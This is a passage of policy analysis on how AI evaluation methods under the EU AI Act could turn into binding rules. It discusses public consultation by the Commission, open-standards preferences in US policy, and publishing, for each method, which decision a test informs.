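The network's members might be slow to admit that this moment had come, so the decision should not rest with them alone. A regulator could refuse to rely on any method that had not gone through public comment. Under a somewhat similar American policy, federal agencies are supposed to prefer technical standards from private bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the Commission consulted the public on its draft rules for evaluations. The Commission could also require public consultation on the test methods it uses.

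A method could still become binding without any official decision. Under the EU's code, a method becomes best practice once the leading companies accept it, and that may not happen on any particular date. France's institute has advised evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. If the AI Office published this information for each method it uses, outsiders could at least see when advice had begun to work as a rule.
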